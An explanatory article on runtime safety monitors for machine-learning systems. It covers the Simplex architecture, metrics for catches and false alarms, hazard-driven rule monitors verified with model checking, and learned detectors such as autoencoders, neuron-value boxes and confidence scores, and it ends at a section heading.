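# Runtime monitors for AI systems: rules, learned detectors or both, and why the monitor should be independent of the model

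## What a runtime monitor does and how its success is measured

A runtime monitor is a component that observes an AI model in operation, called the monitored model, and triggers a protective response when it classifies the situation or the model's output as unsafe. In a car, for instance, the monitored model might find pedestrians in camera images, and the monitor might apply the brakes when the images become too murky to trust. Engineers also build monitors for aircraft landing systems, insulin pumps and language-model agents, which are programs that let a language model take actions such as sending e-mail or running code.

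Conventional safety engineering tries to remove faults before release. Engineers write down what a component must do, then test it against that description or prove that it complies. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why this process suits learned models badly. Nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so developers train a network on examples instead, and testers have no full specification to test against. The network's workings are hard to trace. Camera images can vary in so many ways that no test campaign covers all the conditions of use. A network can also return a wrong answer with high confidence, so its confidence score is a poor warning of errors.

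In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of vehicles and robots that contain large general-purpose models. They argue that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole machine will behave correctly or fail safely, and they would put safeguards around the model instead of treating it as the trusted core. A monitor is one such safeguard. It does not make the model more reliable, but it is meant to keep the model's errors from causing accidents.

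### One monitoring cycle

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a small example built in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car drives along a city street and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. An object detector draws a box around each pedestrian it finds, and the car stops when a box overlaps a danger zone ahead.

The monitor checks the contrast of each camera image and how the positions of the boxes change from one frame to the next. Contrast below a fixed threshold suggests fog or a faulty camera, and a box that suddenly appears in front of the car suggests a ghost detection. Either finding raises an alarm, and the car stops immediately. If there is no alarm, the monitor checks the next frame.

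The fallback is the safe action that follows an alarm. It gets less attention than it should. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitoring go no further than raising the alarm. The most common fallback is a switch to a simpler controller that does not use the suspect model. Where no such controller exists, designers tend to have the system hand control to a person or brake hard. But a driver may need longer to take over than the situation allows, and stopping dead on a motorway is itself dangerous. In milder fallbacks, the system can recompute its answer from a backup sensor or give a less specific one, such as "vehicle" when the model cannot tell a car from a truck.

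Monitors differ mainly in where their decision logic comes from. In a rule-based monitor, sometimes called knowledge-based, people write the logic from what they know of the domain. A household circuit breaker is an everyday example. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) lists it with anti-lock brakes as a device that acts when a system leaves its normal operating limits. The CARLA monitor is also rule-based, even though the detector it checks is a neural network.

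A data-driven monitor learns its logic from examples. A bank's fraud detector, for instance, learns from past card payments and holds up a payment that looks unusual for the cardholder. A hybrid monitor uses both written rules and learned components. The bank's monitor would be a hybrid if it refused every payment above a fixed limit and left the rest to the learned detector.

### Where a monitor can look

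A monitor of any of these kinds needs something to observe, and Ferreira and colleagues distinguish four places.

A runtime monitor can examine the model's inputs before the model processes them. Ordinary image processing can detect water droplets on a lens or unusual lighting. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal images, can detect stranger inputs because it rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. Such a monitor needs no access to the model, so a separate team can build it, but it has no information about which inputs this particular model handles badly.

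As an image passes through a neural network, each layer produces a set of internal values. A monitor can compare the pattern of these values with the patterns it recorded during training. Choosing which layer to use is difficult because the best layer and method vary by dataset, and researchers have not agreed on guidelines.

A model's outputs are easier to access than its internal layers. A monitor can require a minimum confidence score or check that successive outputs are consistent. For example, a detected pedestrian should not repeatedly disappear and reappear between video frames. The rest of the system also acts on the outputs, though they contain less detail than the layers before them.

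The fourth place is outside the model, in separate sensors or records. One monitor in the survey compares a model's labelled map of a street scene with the points from a laser scanner, and another compares detections from a pair of cameras. These checks are powerful for judging shape and distance but help much less with meaning, since a laser scanner cannot read a road sign. For software that handles documents or money, a record that the model did not produce, such as an account ledger, serves the same purpose as a second sensor.

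### Three boundaries around a model

Different research communities have built monitors for different meanings of "unsafe input." *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three of these meanings.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated conditions under which a system should work. For one model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, the ODD requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone, with no more than 10 degrees of roll. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike those the model was trained on. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) input is one that a given model gets wrong, whether or not it resembles the training data.

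The images that satisfy the ODD can be drawn as a large circle containing two smaller circles that partly overlap. One small circle contains the images that resemble the training data, and the other contains the images that the model gets right. The overlap contains familiar images that the model gets right. The rest of the training circle contains images that look familiar but that the model gets wrong, including adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. The rest of the other circle contains unfamiliar images that the model gets right. Images inside the large circle but outside both small ones are permitted by the ODD, but they are unfamiliar and the model gets them wrong. For images outside the large circle, such as those taken in fog, the system should not rely on the model at all.

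The drawing simplifies what happens in practice. A model may happen to be right outside its ODD, and training data may also fall outside it. In the runway-detection experiment, Dario and colleagues had to discard about 36% of their training images for that reason. Still, the drawing shows why an OOD alarm is only a rough substitute for an error alarm. Even a perfect OOD monitor would reject unfamiliar images that the model gets right and pass ordinary-looking ones that it gets wrong.

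The boundaries also need different kinds of monitor. Most ODD monitors are rule-based because the ODD is a written specification. Most OOD monitors are data-driven because they must learn what the training data looked like. The edge of the model's scope is the hardest to find, because locating it exactly would require the right answer to every input, and a system with those answers would not need the model. OMS monitors therefore look for signs of error in the model's internal values and outputs.

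### The Simplex architecture

Engineers paired capable components with simple guards well before they put neural networks into cars. The best-known scheme is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed so that factories and defence systems could replace control software without shutting down. They describe a plant whose last attempt to change its control code had stopped production, and which then never adopted a proven improvement to its process.

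*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts of Simplex: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. In one demonstration, Sha and colleagues invited the audience to put bugs into the software that balanced an upright pendulum. They reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

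Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list through an interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any item. A quick pass then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct however bad the fast program is.

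Physical control rarely allows such a clean check, because nobody can say in the moment whether a steering command is correct. Sha's monitor instead checks whether the machine would stay within its stability margin after the command, and rejects the command if it might not. The Boeing 777 follows this pattern. Its sophisticated main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, with control laws derived from the older 747, can stabilise. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that in Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, the safe controller is a preset roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

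When Simplex is applied to AI, the learned component takes the place of the high-performance controller. Zheng and colleagues use Simplex this way as the runtime layer of their design. Simplex is harder to apply when the model handles perception, because a traditional monitor relies on an accurate estimate of speed, position and nearby obstacles, and the untrusted model supplies part of that estimate. Ferreira and colleagues add that a simple controller that needs no learned perception is often hard to design.

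### Counting catches, misses and false alarms

A monitor can accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones, so a single number can't describe its performance. Guerin and colleagues proposed three measures, which Dario and colleagues express simply as shares of all cases. Safety gain is the share in which the monitor rejects a wrong output, residual hazard is the share in which it accepts a wrong output, and availability cost is the share in which it rejects a correct one.

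Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. The monitor rejects 70 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the correct ones.

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct output | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Safety gain is 70/1,000, or 0.07. Residual hazard is 30/1,000, or 0.03, and availability cost is 90/1,000, or 0.09. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate, here 0.10. None of the three is much use alone, because a monitor that rejected everything would reduce residual hazard to zero but have an availability cost of 0.90.

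The conditional miss rate, which Guerin and colleagues call the false negative rate, is the share of the model's errors that the monitor fails to flag. Here it is 30 out of 100, or 30%, which is the residual hazard divided by the error rate. It matters because residual hazard depends on the quality of both the monitor and the model. If a better model makes only 10 errors in 1,000 and the monitor misses 9 of them, residual hazard drops to 0.009 even though the conditional miss rate rises to 90%. The drop comes entirely from the better model, since the monitor now catches only one error in ten.

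Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it rejects few correct outputs. The monitor in the table rejects only one correct output in ten, but 90 of its 160 alarms are false because correct outputs are much more common than wrong ones.

These shares count every error equally, but in a real system some errors are more dangerous than others. Mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit is worse than mistaking one speed limit for another. Guerin and colleagues' original definitions are therefore broader and compare how safe and how useful the whole system is with and without the monitor. The two ways of scoring can lead to different conclusions about the same monitor. The team ran the CARLA scenario 53 times with faults such as smoke and sun flare in the camera images. Scored by detection errors, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of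 0.065, so it caught about three quarters of the errors with little loss of availability. Scored by accidents and driving time, it had a safety gain of 0.075, a residual hazard of 0.075 and an availability cost of 0.80, so it prevented half of the accidents but lost most of the driving time. Part of that loss came from the rules of the simulation, because an emergency stop ended the run and a single false alarm therefore forfeited every remaining frame.

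Under the broader definition, safety gain can be negative. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor for drones that must make an emergency landing. If the monitor rejects a good landing site, the drone may have no other safe place to land.

### Common-mode failure and independence

The errors a monitor misses depend partly on what it has in common with the model. A common-mode failure occurs when two components fail in the same way at the same time because they share a weakness or a cause. Sha and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that running copies of a program on several computers and taking the majority answer does not protect against a design error, since every copy contains it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a proposal for runtime protection of autonomous systems, extends the warning to learned components and recommends using different algorithms or sensors to reduce shared failures.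 Independence can mean two things here. Two components have engineering independence if they share nothing relevant, such as a sensor, a training set or a design team. They have statistical independence if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely, which directly affects the probability that both fail together. A camera and a laser scanner from different makers can have considerable engineering independence but still lack statistical independence, because thick fog degrades them both.

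## Building a rule-based monitor from a hazard analysis

A single rule, such as "stop if the camera image is too murky", is easy to write, but it is much harder to show that a set of rules covers the dangers that matter. *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a summary of work at the French robotics laboratory LAAS-CNRS, describes the usual way of specifying such rules as ad hoc and notes that existing monitors have few responses beyond cutting the power.

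*SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) describes the laboratory's Safety Monitoring Framework, which starts from a hazard analysis and uses formal verification to generate the rules. Engineers list what can go wrong, state in words what must never happen, and restate that as a condition on quantities the monitor can measure. They then add a margin, choose what the monitor should do inside it, and have a program check the resulting logic.

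*Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) applies these steps to a robot that checks the lamps along airport runways. The French company Sterela was developing it to replace people who do the job between about 1 and 4 in the morning. The robot has four wheels and a light sensor on a side-mounted arm, which must pass 15 to 20 cm above each lamp. An operator supervises from the end of the runway and cannot see the robot.

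### From a hazard to a measurable condition

SMOF begins with HAZOP-UML, in which analysts draw diagrams of each mission, including every message between the operator and the robot, and apply guide words such as "no", "later" and "other than" to each element. For example, applying "other than" to "load the map" gives the case where the operator loads the wrong map and the robot drives through a forbidden area.

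For the airport robot, this produced 1,623 possible deviations. The analysts found an interpretation for 226 of them, rated 97 as having some severity, and extracted ten hazards. Only four were suitable for the monitor: excessive speed, failure to clear the runway, entry into a forbidden zone, and collision. Operating rules covered five others, including the danger that the runway might still be open to aircraft, and the mechanical design covered the last, the risk of leaving debris behind.

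The next step is to turn each hazard into an invariant, a condition that must always hold. This is simple for speed, where "the robot must not go too fast" becomes "measured speed must stay below a maximum".

If an aircraft has to make an emergency landing, the robot must get off the runway. The original plan was for it to drive itself off, but Sterela would then have had to certify the navigation, sensors, motors and battery, and the robot could not measure its battery charge precisely. The analysts decided that the operator should fetch the robot instead. The operator needs to know where the robot is, and the robot regularly transmits its position, so the invariant became "the robot must not move while its communication link is down". This rule is easy to check, but it protects the runway only if the transmitted position is correct and the operator can get there in time. Masson reports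 that no method yet exists for reformulating a safety requirement this way, so it depends on the analysts' expertise.

### Adding a margin

An alarm that sounds when a robot exceeds its speed limit comes too late to keep it below the limit. SMOF therefore divides the possible situations into safe, warning and catastrophic states, so that the robot cannot go from safe to catastrophic without passing through a warning state. The monitor acts in the warning states. Engineers set the width of the warning range for the worst case, given the machine's physics and the time the monitor needs to detect the problem and respond.

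Suppose a car must stop before it reaches an obstacle. The car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), its monitor and brakes take 0.5 s to respond, and it then slows at 6 m/s². It covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m during the response time and another 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m while braking. The monitor must therefore trigger the brakes while the obstacle is at least 26.25 m away. In general, for speed v, response time t and braking rate a, the stopping distance is vt + v²/(2a).

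This calculation assumes perfect measurements, a dry road and a stationary obstacle. Each row below changes one of these assumptions, except the last, which changes all three.

| Condition | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 26.25 m |
| True speed is 0.5 m/s above the reading | 27.8 m |
| Distance reading is 2 m too long | 28.25 m |
| A pedestrian walks towards the car at 5 km/h | 30.4 m |
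| A wet road limits braking to 4 m/s² | 35.6 m |
| All four together | 45.9 m |

The extra margin causes false alarms. With the 2 m distance error alone, the monitor must brake at any reading below 28.25 m, because the obstacle could be only 26.25 m away. The sensor can also read low, so an obstacle at 30 m may produce a reading of 28 m and trigger the brakes 3.75 m earlier than necessary.

With a threshold of 45.9 m, the problem is much worse. A driver who plans an ordinary stop at 3 m/s² starts braking 37.5 m from the obstacle, so the monitor would trigger an emergency stop before the driver touched the brake. Better sensors and a direct measurement of road grip would let engineers reduce the margin without accepting more risk.

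### Choosing the fallback

Stopping, the obvious fallback for a robot, can do harm. Masson cites a study that found that most accidents between people and robots involve crushing someone against an object. If the robot simply shuts down, that person stays trapped.

A fallback can also make the machine useless, as when a robot obeys a speed limit by never moving. SMOF therefore also requires a set of rules to be permissive, meaning that the robot can still reach the states it needs for its work. By default, every non-catastrophic state must remain reachable from every other such state.

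A Kuka factory robot with an arm on a mobile platform shows why the requirement matters. *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) presents 13 invariants for this robot, one of which limits the platform's speed while the arm is extended. If the monitor can only brake, it has to keep the platform slow at all times to be safe, because a folded arm might extend at any moment. The designers therefore let the monitor lock the arm as well. It brakes if the arm is extended as the platform approaches the speed limit, and it locks a folded arm so that the platform can safely go faster.

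Extra fallbacks cost money because they may require new actuators or software that must be highly reliable. Designers sometimes accept a less permissive rule instead. For example, the airport robot stops completely when it gets too close to a forbidden zone, and a person has to move it before it can continue.

The lamps posed a different problem because the robot's two original laser scanners, mounted low on the platform, did not measure the height of obstacles. They could not distinguish a lamp from a person's leg, so a safe rule would have stopped the robot before it reached any lamp. The designers added a third scanner higher up, on the arm. If a low scanner detects an object that the high one does not, the object is low enough to pass under the sensor. The monitor stops the robot when a tall obstacle comes near, but when a low obstacle is beside the platform, it only prevents the robot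 from turning towards that obstacle.

### Writing a rule with a time limit

The stopping-distance rule applies to a single instant, but many safety requirements also involve time. Engineers often write these in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measured quantities may change. Here is a rule for the car:

*Whenever the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, the car must brake at 6 m/s² or more within 0.5 s.*

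In symbols, this is G(d < D → F[0, 0.5] b ≥ 6), where d is the distance to the obstacle, D is the stopping distance at the current speed and b is the braking rate. G means "at all times", the arrow means "if … then", and F[0, 0.5] means "at some moment in the next 0.5 seconds".

Writing the rule this precisely also shows that the car could satisfy it by braking briefly and then hitting the obstacle anyway. A better version would require the car to keep braking until it stops or the obstacle is no longer in the way.

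Signal temporal logic can also measure how close a condition is to failing. If the condition is "distance must exceed 26.25 m", a reading of 30 m satisfies it by 3.75 m and a reading of 25 m violates it by 1.25 m. A monitor can use this margin to act before the condition fails.

With a rule about the future, a monitor may have to wait for the time limit to expire before it can confirm a violation. The car travels 7.5 m in 0.5 s. It is therefore better to use the distance condition to trigger the brakes and the timed rule to check that they responded, with a second brake in reserve. Schirmer's (2026) thesis on monitoring autonomous systems such as drones shows how to map aviation safety documents to monitors. It also combines temporal languages with behaviour trees, which roboticists use to break a task into smaller steps.

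### What formal verification proves

A monitor that evaluates a temporal rule checks one journey as it happens. Model checking, the method SMOF uses, examines every possible journey in a simplified model before the robot enters service.

The model for the airport robot's speed limit has three states: below the warning band, inside it, and at or above the limit. Engineers specify that speed can move only one state at a time, and that braking stops it from rising further if the robot has only just entered the warning band. SMOF tries different assignments of fallbacks to warning states. For each one, a program called NuSMV checks whether the robot can still reach the catastrophic state and whether it can still reach all the others. The only solution here is to brake as soon as the speed enters the warning band.

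The proof shows that no sequence of steps in the model leads to the catastrophic state. It applies to the real robot only if the model is accurate. The sensors must report the right state, the brakes must work as described, the warning band must be wide enough, and the monitor's software must implement the rule correctly. A mistake in any of these can cause an accident even if the proof is correct.

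Some assumptions are about the robot's surroundings. Masson's collision model treats low obstacles as stationary, which is true of lamps but not of small animals such as hedgehogs. It also relies on an operating rule that keeps other vehicles off the runway, and the stopping threshold assumes that pedestrians move at no more than about 5 km/h. Under the model, the robot is not responsible for being hit from behind. These assumptions are reasonable for a closed runway at night, but an engineer who reused the monitor in a warehouse would have to reconsider each of them.

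The method also works less well with larger models. Masson first represented the obstacle as a single point, which gave 16 warning states. A more realistic version, with several obstacles of different sizes, had 94. The thorough search could not finish in a realistic time, and a faster search ended after 4 minutes without finding a solution. Masson then wrote the rules by hand, guided by the results from the simpler model, and used NuSMV to confirm that they were safe and permissive. So model checking can still be useful when the automatic search for rules fails, because checking a proposed set of rules is easier than finding one.

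Rules that are safe separately may conflict when combined. Masson gives the example of a car that must brake when it gets too close to the vehicle in front and accelerate when the vehicle behind gets too close. In dense traffic both rules could apply at once. To find such conflicts, engineers merge the models and use NuSMV to search for a situation that triggers incompatible fallbacks. The program detects blatant contradictions easily, but engineers have to list the less obvious incompatible pairs themselves. The four sets of rules for the airport robot passed this check.

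### The case for rules

Rules are attractive partly because people can read them. A safety assessor can ask where the 6 m/s² in the stopping-distance formula came from and demand a brake test. After an accident, investigators can work out which condition triggered or failed to trigger. Rules get harder to read as their number grows. For the simpler collision model, SMOF produced a list of 16 warning states that Masson found hard to read, and reducing it to two short rules took manual work.

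Rules also need little computation. The stopping-distance check takes a few multiplications, a division and a comparison, which even a small processor can complete in microseconds, so nearly all the delay comes from the sensors and brakes.

Rules don't need training data either, which is a particular advantage for rare dangers. An engineer can write a rule against robots entering a forbidden zone without collecting examples of it happening. Rules can also contain information that the monitored model never received. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, describes a model that learned to recommend treatments from the records of several hospitals. If one hospital has its own protocol, a monitor can flag recommendations that depart from it. Onnes argues that learning the intended behaviour from data would be ineffective here, because it would produce another model much like the one being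 monitored.

People still have to decide what the rules should require. Onnes points out that a monitor for fair lending needs a definition of fairness, which the training data may not contain. Writing the definition as a rule lets people inspect it but does not show that it is a good one.

### Missing hazards and wrong thresholds

A rule-based monitor protects only against hazards that its designers wrote rules for. Masson recalls a security robot that ran into a toddler at a Californian shopping centre in 2016. The following year, a robot of the same model fell down stairs into a fountain in Washington. A rule against hitting people would not have prevented the second accident, even if the rule had been thoroughly verified.

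HAZOP-UML reduces this risk by making analysts consider each part of a mission, but they can only examine the parts that appear in their diagrams. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes the expertise needed to formulate the hazards as the method's main limitation. In their templates for arguing that autonomous systems are safe, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list untreated hazards among the reasons to doubt such an argument. Formal verification does not remove that doubt, since it only checks the hazards that engineers have put into the model.

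A rule can also address the right hazard but use the wrong threshold. If the car's monitor uses the 26.25 m threshold on a wet road where the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², it triggers as designed, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 8.7 m/s (31 km/h). Engineers can set such thresholds from recorded data instead of assumptions, although this introduces some of the problems of learned monitors.

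### When a rule cannot be written over the sensor data

For perception, even a well-understood hazard may be impossible to express as a usable rule. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser measures the distance to an object but can't identify it, so a rule that uses the laser alone would have to stop the car for every object, making the car of little use in traffic.

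The camera image contains the missing information, but nobody can write it as a condition on raw pixel values. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the monitor has to supervise the network that locates pedestrians.

The example slightly understates what a laser can do. Successive readings also give an object's speed, and an object moving at 12 m/s is not a pedestrian. But at walking pace, a car creeping forward in a queue and a person stepping into the road may still produce similar readings. The airport robot did not have this problem because its rule needed only an object's height, which a second laser could measure.

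If another sensor can measure the relevant quantity, engineers can write a working rule without understanding the model. For example, a distance sensor and a speedometer are enough to check whether a car can stop in time, whatever its neural network has detected. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, accept this use of rules but argue that it rarely works for image classification, because usually no separate source without machine learning can confirm what an object is.

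The same paper discusses model assertions, which are rules about a model's inputs and outputs that indicate when an error is likely. One example is the CARLA monitor's check for boxes that suddenly appear. Another is a rule against flickering detections. If the model detects a pedestrian in one video frame and again two frames later, but not in the frame between, the monitor reports a probable error. Engineers can write this rule without specifying what a pedestrian looks like.

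The flicker rule has to wait for the next frame, which takes about 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second. In that time, a car at 15 m/s travels half a metre. The rule can also raise a false alarm when a pedestrian passes behind a lamp post. More seriously, it detects only inconsistent errors. If the network misses a pedestrian in every frame, or labels a lorry as open sky throughout, its outputs are consistent and the rule does not trigger. Such errors may be the most dangerous, because the car has no later correct detection to react to.

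Hazard analysis may still help by showing which of the model's errors matter. In a 2024 survey, Ferreira and colleagues describe research in which an obstacle detector's mistakes were dangerous only at certain combinations of speed and distance. At 15 m/s, for example, missing a parked car in one frame is harmless at 200 m but dangerous at 30 m. Engineers could build monitors only for the dangerous situations and collect more test data on them. Ferreira and colleagues knew of no monitor for a learned model that had been designed this way.

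## Training a data-driven monitor

When engineers cannot write a rule for the input, as with raw pixel values, they can train a detector on examples of normal operation. They must decide what it should catch, choose a signal, fit the detector to data, set the alarm threshold, and test it on kinds of failure absent from the data. Researchers have put most of their effort into signals and much less into thresholds, although a badly set threshold can ruin a good detector.

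### Unusual inputs or model errors

Engineers can design the detector to flag unusual (OOD) inputs or inputs that the model gets wrong (OMS). Either way, they usually fit it to the model's own training data, because they have few examples of real failures. The choice of target mostly affects how they evaluate the detector.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), by the four researchers who proposed the safety-gain measures, argues that only the model's errors should count, because "out of distribution" has no clear boundary. The researchers took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and brightened the images in steps. A network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, but nothing marked the step at which the images stopped being normal. It is easy, however, to check whether an answer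 is wrong when the images are labelled.

Their main experiment measured how many of the model's errors a perfect OOD monitor would catch. They could simulate one because they knew which images they had taken from elsewhere or altered. They tested 27 sets of unusual images on two networks each, for a total of 54 scenarios. Some sets contained objects from unknown classes, others had changes in brightness, blur or pixelation, and the rest were adversarial. The OOD monitor should do best on unknown objects, because the model's answer is always wrong there, but it still missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most of those scenarios. It did worse on the altered and adversarial images.

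A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rejects every image of an unknown object but still misses the model's errors on ordinary images. Suppose a model processes 10,000 ordinary images, with a 7% error rate, and 10,000 images of unknown objects, where every prediction is wrong. The monitor catches the 10,000 errors on unknown objects and misses the 700 on ordinary images, so its conditional miss rate (the share of errors it misses) is 6.5%. Unknown objects are likely to be much rarer in real use. With only 100 of them, the same monitor catches 100 errors and misses 700, which raises its conditional miss rate to 87.5%.

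Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking changed with the detection target. A team that picks the monitor with the best OOD score may therefore not get the one that catches the most errors.

### Monitoring the inputs

The simplest input signals are image statistics. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor for a model that inspects welds on car axles for Renault. The engineers altered the brightness of test images, measured how well the model classified them, and set limits where its performance dropped sharply. They did the same for blur. The monitor still follows a written rule, but with thresholds derived from data, and raises an alarm when an image falls outside either range.

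LNE, a French testing and certification body, evaluated this monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor detected 90% to 100% of the badly degraded images, depending on the type of degradation, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. LNE counted an alarm as correct if the image was noticeably degraded, whether or not the model had misjudged the weld, so these figures do not measure how many inspection errors the monitor would catch.

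An autoencoder can detect changes that nobody thought to measure, because it rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. The monitor measures the error by subtracting the rebuilt image from the original pixel by pixel, squaring the differences and averaging them. For example, if an image has four pixels with values 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and the autoencoder rebuilds them as 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0.01, and their average is 0.0075. With a threshold of 0.02, the monitor would accept this image but raise an alarm for an unfamiliar image with an average error of 0.075.

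This average weights every pixel equally. Heavy snow changes the whole image and produces a large error, but a distant child in an unusual costume changes only a few pixels and barely raises it. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025), a survey of monitors that leave the model unmodified, likewise concludes that input monitors work for obvious anomalies but have difficulty with subtler ones.

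### Drawing boxes around internal values

Box abstraction uses the values inside the network. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) assume that inputs of the same class produce similar values in the layers near the output. Their method records each neuron's lowest and highest values for each class, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new input produces values outside those ranges.

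Their example uses a layer of two neurons and two classes, A and B. Four training inputs of class A produce the pairs (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The first neuron's values range from 0.30 to 0.52 and the second's from 0.45 to 0.51. On a graph, these intervals form a rectangle, the "box" for class A. Five inputs of class B give a second box.

| Class | First neuron | Second neuron |
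|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| B | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

In operation, the monitor looks up the box for the class that the model has predicted. Suppose the model answers "A" for each of these new inputs:

| Values of the two neurons | Monitor's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.50) | Accept | Both values are in range |
| (0.45, 0.30) | Reject | The second value is too low |
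| (0.02, 0.35) | Reject | The pair fits class B, not class A |
| (0.30, 0.51) | Accept | Both values are in range |
| (0.53, 0.48) | Reject | The first value is just too high |

The last two decisions are questionable. The pair (0.30, 0.51) lies in a corner of the box away from all four training inputs, and the monitor accepts it only because each value is within its own range. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes how a single box can enclose unusual inputs. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting the training values of each class into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each cluster.

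The pair (0.53, 0.48) may be a false alarm, since it misses the box by only 0.01. Engineers can enlarge the box to accept such cases. If they stretch it by 10% around its centre, the first interval becomes 0.289 to 0.531 and the monitor accepts the pair. The larger box also lets in more inputs that the monitor should reject.

Training images that the network misclassifies can also stretch a box. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to lie far from the others in their class. Leaving misclassified images out when fitting the boxes raised the average share of the model's errors that the monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct.

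A real layer may have a hundred neurons, but the monitor stores only two numbers per neuron for each box. In tests by Henzinger and colleagues, checking an image took less than a millisecond on a laptop.

### Using the model's confidence

A confidence monitor needs only the model's output. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the monitor requires at least 0.9 for the leading class, it rejects this output. With raw scores of 6, 2 and 1, the leading class gets about 0.98 and the monitor accepts the output.

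Training does not make a network less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing and tested it on a fourth. It often assigned the unknown garments to a known class with near certainty, as it did with familiar ones. Even confidence thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 performed poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes.

Softmax also discards the overall size of the raw scores. Scores of 14, 12 and 11 give the same result as 4, 2 and 1, because only the differences matter. The energy score, a popular alternative, is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores, the total that softmax divides by. It is about 4.2 for the smaller scores and 14.2 for the larger ones, so a low value can indicate that no class matches the input strongly.

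Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary, so a network that makes the same mistake on every run will look certain. According to *Synergistic Simplex*, such uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but give no deterministic guarantee of safety.

### Setting the threshold

All of these methods except the basic box produce a score, and engineers must choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. To do this, they need held-out data, meaning examples used to train neither the model nor the detector. Training data would make the monitor look better than it is. A box monitor, for example, accepts every input used to build its boxes, so it would appear to raise no false alarms.

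Engineers often set the monitor's threshold so that it accepts 95% of the model's correct outputs on held-out images and rejects the 5% with the most suspicious scores. This fixes the false alarm rate on similar data but doesn't take into account how many errors the monitor catches.

Engineers can instead try every threshold and keep the one that best balances catching errors against raising false alarms. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, compared ways of measuring that balance. One is the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 experiments, tuning for F1 produced a monitor that rejected everything. This can happen when errors dominate the tuning data. If 90% of the outputs are wrong, a monitor that rejects them all catches every error, and 90% of its alarms are correct, so its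 F1 score is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

The g-mean avoids this problem. It is the square root of the product of the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs accepted. A monitor that catches 70% of errors and accepts 90% of correct outputs scores √(0.7 × 0.9), or 0.79, and one that rejects everything scores zero. In the experiments, tuning for g-mean gave a better balance than the 95% rule. But the g-mean weights the two shares equally, and a designer who fears a missed pedestrian more than an unnecessary stop may reasonably choose a stricter threshold.

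### How false alarms add up

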